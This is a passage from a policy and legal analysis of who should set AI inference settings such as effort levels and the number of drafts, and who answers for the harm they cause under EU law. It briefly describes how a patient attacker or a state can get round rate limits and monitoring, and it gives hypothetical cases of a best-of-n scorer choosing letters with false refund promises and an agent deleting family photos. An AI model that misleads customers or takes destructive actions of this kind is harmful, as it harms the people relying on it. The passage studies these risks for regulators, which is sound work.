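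For the refund assistant, these records would show how much computation the travel company used, but not that a scorer chose among eight drafts. A regulator would need the company's own log to see that.

Rate limits cap how quickly a customer can use a model. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. A regulator could change what customers can do by changing these limits, without any new technology.

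A rate limit slows heavy use of a model but does not prevent it if the customer is willing to wait. At 50 requests a minute, the travel company could draw 512 drafts for one letter in just over ten minutes. At 4,000 a minute, it would need about eight seconds. A project that sends the model 30 million input tokens would take almost 17 hours at the lower limit and three minutes at the higher one. The lower limit would give a provider time to notice an attack, but it would not stop a patient attacker if nobody was watching.

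The readiness ratings are one person's judgment. As a modest check, a second rater independently scored seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning, one step lower. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses; without that credit, it is 0.53. With the second rater's lower ratings, Ansari would have counted thirteen mechanisms with a commercial basis.

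Readiness also depends on who is trying to get around a mechanism. Ansari rated each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, at three levels of capability. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and seventeen were inadequate.

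Most of the mechanisms fail against states because they rely on the honesty of whoever runs the model. A state can run a model on its own chips, where it controls the meters, filters and quotas. Ansari rates three mechanisms as offering partial protection: secure hardware that certifies what it runs, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that even a state must cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a state that wants a few very long runs on its own machines would never cross that boundary.

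This finding matters a good deal for an international agreement but very little for the refund desk. The travel company has no secret data center, and a regulator can fine it for false records, so the mechanisms are strong enough for rules about ordinary businesses. They would not reveal whether a hostile government was running a model for billions of tokens, which is why Ansari thinks controls on hardware would have to cover that case.

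### Why regulators should rarely choose the number

A regulator that sets values directly takes on a job that developers and deployers already find difficult, and its rules would quickly go out of date. A 2025 rule capping Claude's thinking budget at 10,000 tokens would not have affected Claude Opus 4.7 a year later, because Anthropic had removed that setting.

A limit on total tokens would still work after a change like that, but progress makes it less effective over time. Ansari estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year and argues that inference limits weaken in the same way. If the tokens needed for some dangerous task fell at that rate, a ceiling of 10 million would have to drop to 3.3 million after one year and 1.1 million after two. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. An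 unchanged ceiling would be nine times too high by then.

The right limit also varies by task, and sorting products by industry wouldn't solve this. Two travel companies could use the same model for the same kind of letter but have different scorers, so six drafts would be best for one and sixty would be safe for the other. A regulator would have to test both scorers, and test them again after every update. The main exception is dangerous biology, where a regulator can accept a limit that is too strict for most users instead of finding the best one for each.

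Enforcing a value also means checking how people use the model. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow sufficiently detailed monitoring. A request may come from one country, go to a company based in a second and run in a data center in a third, so several privacy laws may apply. Data retention rules can also conflict with existing contracts. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but it lets approved customers choose not to have their data stored at all.

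Goemans and colleagues suggest reducing the intrusion by combining signals. A cloud company would read a customer's logs only if a classifier found signs of dangerous content and the customer's use of computation also jumped. Suppose ten of a million daily sessions are malicious, and the classifier catches 90% of those but flags 1% of honest sessions. Reading everything it flagged would expose about 10,000 honest sessions. If 80% of malicious sessions and 2% of honest ones also use unusually large amounts of computation, requiring both signals would reduce the number of honest sessions exposed to about 200 and still catch about seven of the ten malicious ones.

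The real number of honest sessions would be higher, because legitimate security researchers often trigger both signals. Goemans and colleagues would therefore exempt verified users whose activity fits their stated purpose. They also doubt that misuse will always need enough computation to stand out, and say nobody has yet investigated the legal and commercial feasibility in depth.

Routine logs are less intrusive if the company keeps them and a regulator can inspect them only after a complaint. The company can record the model, effort level, number of drafts and scorer version without including customer data. But an investigator would also need the text of the drafts to find out whether the scorer chose one with a false promise over seven honest ones.

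### A rule that leaves the number to the firm

European regulators faced a similar choice with trading algorithms, which can send thousands of faulty orders before anyone notices. Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to check every order before it reaches the market. Their systems must block orders priced outside a set range and limit the value and volume of each order and the number of messages sent to an exchange. The systems must also switch off a strategy after it has repeated a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.

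The regulation leaves firms to set their own limits on market and credit risk according to their capital, strategy and tolerance for risk, but it is more specific about testing. Each year, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

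A similar rule for AI would require the travel company to limit the number of drafts and retries for each letter, and to pass the case to an employee when the software reached that limit. The company might choose eight drafts, measure false promises at eight and sixteen, and record why it considered eight acceptable. If it installed a better scorer, it could test again and change the limit the same week without asking permission.

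The trading rule also divides control between companies. A firm that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange through its systems must apply its own checks to those orders, and only the firm may change the limits. A developer could similarly control an upper limit on each customer's account, while the deployer could choose a lower one for its product.

Requiring firms to set limits doesn't ensure that the limits are good. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Britain had kept the EU rule after Brexit, and its regulators later fined the business about £62 million for failures in its controls. An AI regulator would likewise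 need the power to challenge a limit that was plainly too loose.

The analogy is weakest in what the limits measure. A maximum order value of €1 million directly limits how much a firm can buy or sell by mistake in one order, but a maximum of eight drafts does not limit the harm a false promise can cause. An AI rule would therefore have to require companies to measure errors as well as set a limit.

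Companies also differ in their incentives to set sensible limits. A trading firm has a reason to do so because it usually loses its own money when its algorithm goes wrong, though it can also disrupt the market. A travel company, by contrast, profits when its scorer favors letters that discourage valid claims. If a regulator let the company choose the number of drafts without examining the scorer, the company could comply fully and still mislead its customers.

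Trading is also easier to oversee than AI deployment, because investment firms need a license and exchanges record every order and apply their own limits. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs no license to do so, and a regulator may not know the product exists. A rule like this would be easiest to introduce in industries such as banking and insurance, where a supervisor already has access to company records.

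## Who answers for harm under each arrangement

Some false promises will still reach customers no matter who limits the number of drafts, and somebody will have to answer for them. Answering for them can mean three separate things. The first is being able to explain what happened, including which setting the system used and which drafts the scorer rejected. The second is having a duty to choose the setting carefully. The third is paying for the harm, which the law sometimes requires even of a party that wasn't careless.

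The party that pays for a harm may not be the one that can explain it. Suppose a travel company rents a service that writes eight drafts of a customer letter on the developer's servers and returns one, and that letter harms the customer. Only the developer can explain how the service chose that draft. The travel company may have had a duty to test the service before using it, and it will probably pay the customer. It could pay every such claim without ever learning that the number of drafts caused the harm.

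### Where responsibility and control come apart

A natural principle is that whoever can change a setting should answer for its effects. This gives those who can prevent harm a reason to do so, and it spares people blame for settings they couldn't change. But it works well only if whoever controls the setting also knows what it does.

A party can appear to control a setting without actually controlling it, as when an intermediary drops the travel company's request for "low" effort and the model runs at "high". Blaming the company for choosing "high" would make no sense, but it could have found the error by comparing token counts on its bill. A fairer principle is that a party answers for a setting if it could change it and either knew the effect or could reasonably have found out. By that standard, the company should know its error rate, since checking 200 sent letters at five minutes each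 takes about 17 hours and, at eight drafts, should reveal about 15 false promises. A customer who presses a "think harder" button can't run such a test.

Two parties' choices can also combine to cause harm. Suppose a new version of the model raises the share of drafts with a false promise from 1% to 2%, just as the company goes from one draft to eight.

| Chance of sending a false promise | One draft | Eight drafts |
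|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| New model | 2.0% | 14.9% |

The developer's change alone would add 1 percentage point and the company's alone 6.7, but together they add 13.9. The other 6.2 points arise only when both changes are made. Splitting them evenly would assign about 4.1 points in total to the developer and 9.8 to the company, but an even split is arbitrary. The company should bear more of the 6.2 points if the developer announced the new version, because the company then knew about both changes and could have tested them together, and the developer should bear more if it replaced the model without notice.

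Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital that uses one vendor's system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another vendor's to watch for deterioration on the ward. The ward system raises fewer alarms for patients the first system rates as low-risk. The first vendor then improves its estimates for elderly patients. The ward system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Only the hospital has both systems, so it is the sensible party to test them together, but it can do so only if the first vendor tells it about the update.

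Sometimes the model sets how hard it optimizes, as when it decides how long to reason. Nobody can collect damages from a model, so responsibility has to go to one of the firms that shaped the decision. The developer trained the model's habits, so it should answer for the harm if the model reasons too little on hard cases at an effort level the developer recommends. The deployer should answer if it chose "low" effort for a task that its own tests showed needed more.

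### The parties in European law

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and it defines those roles differently from everyday usage. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as it has stood since July 2026. A "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a firm that builds a tool only for itself can be a provider.

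| Party | Role under the AI Act | Role under the new product liability rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Manufacturer of the model, usually as a component |
| Travel company that builds its own assistant | Probably both provider and deployer of the assistant | Manufacturer of the assistant |
| Firm that buys a finished assistant | Deployer | Usually none, unless it substantially modifies the product and supplies it to others |
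| Customer writing about a private trip | Neither | Possible claimant |

The Act's most detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for a fixed list of purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Writing refund letters is not on the list, so the travel company has none of these detailed duties, however many drafts it generates.

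### Instructions, logs and postponed duties

A retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants, another of Schnurr's examples, would have such duties. The retailer is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. Suppose the vendor lets customers choose the model's reasoning effort and has found that rankings are less accurate at the "low" setting.

The vendor's instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and list known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect its accuracy. A low effort level would be such a circumstance. The vendor's technical documentation must also describe what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters, so if the system used best-of-n, the documentation would have to describe the scorer's objective.

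The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. If the instructions require "medium" effort or higher and the retailer selects "low" to save money, it breaks the requirement to follow them. If they don't mention effort, the vendor is more likely to be at fault. The vendor can therefore define a safe range of settings, and the retailer has to stay within it.

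High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Both companies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, but doesn't mention effort levels or numbers of drafts. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include a record of each use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who verified the result. Legislators could write a similar list for inference-time settings.

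None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027, for models already on the market by then) |
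| High-risk duties for listed purposes, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 |

Even then, most systems already in use will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A retailer that installs its ranking system in November 2027 could use it for years without these duties. The Act relies on fines and orders from authorities, so an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected would have to seek compensation under other laws. Ansari cites another researcher, Kontosis, who argues that the Act gives duties to the developers of general-purpose models but leaves accountability for harm after deployment largely unresolved.

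### Whether a new setting makes a new system

Under the amended Act, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must supply documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. If moving an effort slider counted as a substantial modification, a retailer could take on a vendor's duties just by changing that setting.

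A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr describes an HR department that uses the vendor's controls to adjust scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification and asks the Commission's AI Office to settle the question in guidelines that were still in preparation in June 2026. No authority appears to have decided it. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and the project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

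The definition suggests different answers for three situations:

- **The vendor assessed the whole range it offers.** It planned for every value, so choosing one is not a substantial modification.
- **The vendor offered "max" but assessed only "low" and "medium".** The retailer can argue that the vendor must have foreseen the use of a setting it sold. The vendor can reply that the assessment didn't cover it.
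- **The retailer adds best-of-n itself.** If it submits each application eight times and keeps the highest score, it has built something the vendor never offered. It is then most likely to become the provider, provided that the change affects compliance.

Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and that this choice determines who has to reassess the system later. A vendor could therefore assess a narrow range of settings, sell a wider range and leave its customers with the legal risk. The guidelines could prevent this by treating every setting a vendor offers as part of what it planned.

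A change to a system's purpose is easier to judge than a change to its settings. A company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no settings. But Schnurr finds this rule poorly suited to agents that start doing a high-risk task that nobody assigned to them.

### Harm from a defective product

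The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. A 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

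Under the new directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer who believes a false promise of a refund can't use it. It also does not cover data used for professional purposes. If GPT-5.6 Sol had destroyed a company's work on those three virtual machines in Europe, the company would have had no claim under the directive.

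Suppose an app company sells an agent that tidies photo collections, built on a developer's closed model. A father sets the effort level to "max", and the agent keeps going until it has deleted 3,000 pictures it mistook for duplicates. The family has no backup and might have a claim for the loss.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by someone who isn't concentrating, and it includes choosing a setting that the app displays. A warning that "max" may delete files would not by itself make a defective app safe. Instructions therefore matter less here than under the AI Act, which a deployer can breach by not following them.

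The app company is liable as the manufacturer. The developer is liable too if its model is a defective component that made the app defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design, for example, that the app let the model delete pictures without asking. If both companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other under national law. A term in the app's contract can't remove the family's right to compensation, but a court may reduce the amount if the father was also at fault.

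Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If the app company made "max" the default six months after launch, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the app was safe at launch. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior also remains liable for that behavior, so it would not help the company to show that the model had set its own running time.

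It is less clear whether a developer that has published its model's weights is able to supply updates, in the directive's sense, because it can release a new version. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable for the model's defects.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a company that never tested "max" cannot use the defence if an ordinary test would have revealed the deletions.

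Under the directive's own rule, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. Someone who makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product to others or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer.

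The father would not, because he only used the app at home. A business that removed the app's limit on deletions and resold it might. Changes that the original manufacturer authorizes stay within its control, and offering an effort slider looks like authorization. A developer that merely fails to stop customers from sending the same request eight times has probably not authorized a best-of-eight system. Similarly, under the directive, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the connection technically possible.

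### When the assistant makes a false promise

The refund customer has to rely on national law about contracts and careless statements. The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused. Its policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not cover applications after travel.

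The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

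Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt won the case without that information. A customer has to prove what the assistant wrote and the loss that followed, but does not have to prove which of eight drafts the scorer ranked highest. The decision therefore helps customers recover their losses but gives the company little reason to investigate the assistant's settings.

The decision also has limited legal weight, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. In a message to a legal discussion group titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

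The refund customer might have trouble proving reliance. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, so the false statement caused a loss. A customer whose flight is already cancelled may lose nothing by believing a false promise for a week. If the customer books a $400 hotel room because of the promise, the claim looks much more like Moffatt's. Some legal systems might also enforce the promise as a contract.

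Few people will pursue such a small sum. Moffatt's case took 15 months from the first application to the decision. If the travel company sends 1,000 letters a week with eight drafts each, and every customer who gets a false promise loses $400, customers would lose about $31,000 a week. If one in twenty claimed successfully, the company would pay about $1,500, which might be less than it gained from higher satisfaction scores. Liability after the harm is therefore a weak substitute for a duty to test the setting beforehand.

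### Four versions of the refund assistant

Suppose a letter promises a customer $400 they are not owed, and the customer spends $400 on a hotel because of it. The company pays first in almost every arrangement, because the customer dealt with the company and the letter carried its name. Who controls n, the number of drafts, mainly affects who can explain the error and who ultimately bears the cost.

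**The developer fixes n.** The developer generates eight drafts of a letter, uses its own scorer to pick one and returns it to the company. It could have used fewer drafts or a better scorer, but it lacks the records of what customers are owed. The company could have tested the letters, compared each promised amount with the fare rules or rejected the service. Only the developer has the other seven drafts, so the company needs a contract that gives it access to them. The contract also determines whether the company can recover the $400.

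**The deployer chooses n.** The company chooses to generate eight drafts and supplies the scorer. Responsibility is clearest under this arrangement because the company could have prevented the error and, if it kept the drafts, can prove what happened. The company pays for the harm. The developer would share the blame mainly if it knew that its model often invented refunds and didn't tell its customers.

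**The user raises n.** The company adds an "Improve this answer" button that increases the number of drafts from 8 to 64. A customer presses it, and the chance of a false promise rises from 8% to 47%. The customer chose the setting but had no way of knowing that an "improved" answer was more likely to be false. The company should pay because it designed the button. If the user is instead a travel agency that writes to its own clients and ignores a clear instruction to stay at eight drafts, the agency would probably have to compensate its client, with little prospect of recovering the money from the company.

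**A regulator caps n.** Suppose the law allows at most eight drafts and the company uses all eight. Complying with the cap would be a weak defence, because the company could have chosen two. The product liability directive applies a similar rule to injuries and lost data, where complying with legal requirements exempts a manufacturer only if that compliance caused the defect. If the regulator had required exactly eight drafts, the company would have a much stronger defence. The customer might then have nobody to claim from, because suing a public authority over a badly chosen rule is difficult in many countries.

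| Who sets n | Who could have prevented the error | Who could prove what happened | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer, and the company through testing | Developer | Company first, then perhaps the developer |
| Deployer | Company | Company | Company |
| User, with a button | Company | Company | Company |
| Regulator, with a ceiling | Company, by going lower | Company, if it must keep logs | Company |
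| Regulator, with a fixed value | Regulator, and the company through a better scorer or a check | Company, if it must keep logs | Uncertain |

The last column is a prediction, since courts have had little occasion to rule on such settings and national laws differ.

### What a log must record

The company can prove what happened only if its log includes more than the letter it sent. A useful record for one letter might contain the following:

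| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Values requested | Effort "max", eight drafts | What the company intended |
| Values applied | Effort "high", eight drafts | What the system did |
| Who chose each value | Effort: support manager on May 4; drafts: software default | Who had to take care |
| Model and scorer versions | Scorer 14, installed on March 3 | Whether earlier tests still apply |
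| Drafts, scores and order | Sixth draft sent | Whether a lower number would have prevented the error |

The log needs both the requested and applied values because they can differ even when every request succeeds. On Claude models older than 4.6, OpenRouter turns a request for "max" effort into "high". If a request to Opus 4.7 contains both an effort level and a "verbosity" value, verbosity determines the effort. Only the company that runs the model, or the intermediary that converts the request, can report the value applied, so they should have to report it. Until they do, the travel company can record the number of reasoning tokens as a rough check. Declaring maximum budgets, as proposed, would not help much, because a maximum doesn't show which value was used for a particular letter.

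If nobody chose a value, the log should record the default value itself, since defaults change, and who set it. The entry should also identify any test that supported the choice. A company that chose eight drafts after measuring the errors is in a better position than one that left the software as it was, even if both sent the same false promise.

An investigator can use the rejected drafts to estimate whether a lower setting would have avoided the harm. For example, if one of eight drafts contained the false promise and the system wrote it sixth, a limit of five would have prevented this letter. If the system wrote all eight at once, the order means little, but k drafts picked at random would include the false one with probability k/8. The tribunal in Moffatt's case used "more likely than not" as its standard of proof. With three drafts, the chance of including the false one is 37.5%, so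 the company would more likely than not have sent a letter without the false promise. With five drafts, the chance is 62.5%, so the argument no longer meets that standard.

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. The manufacturer must also disclose the relevant evidence it has once a claimant has made a plausible case, and if it doesn't, the court again presumes a defect. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal likewise assumed that fare information Air Canada had failed to provide would not have helped the airline.

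But no specific rule in the AI Act requires the travel company to log its drafts. If it deletes them, it has nothing to disclose, and it may be better off in court than a competitor that kept careful records. A legal duty to keep such logs would remove that advantage.

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for many claims. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, normally up to ten years after the product's release. Three years of logs would take up only about 10 gigabytes, assuming 1,000 letters a week and about 64 kilobytes for each letter's eight 2,000-token drafts. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the drafts contain customers' personal details. The company could reduce the privacy risk by keeping the settings and scores for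 every letter, but the full drafts only for letters that promise money.
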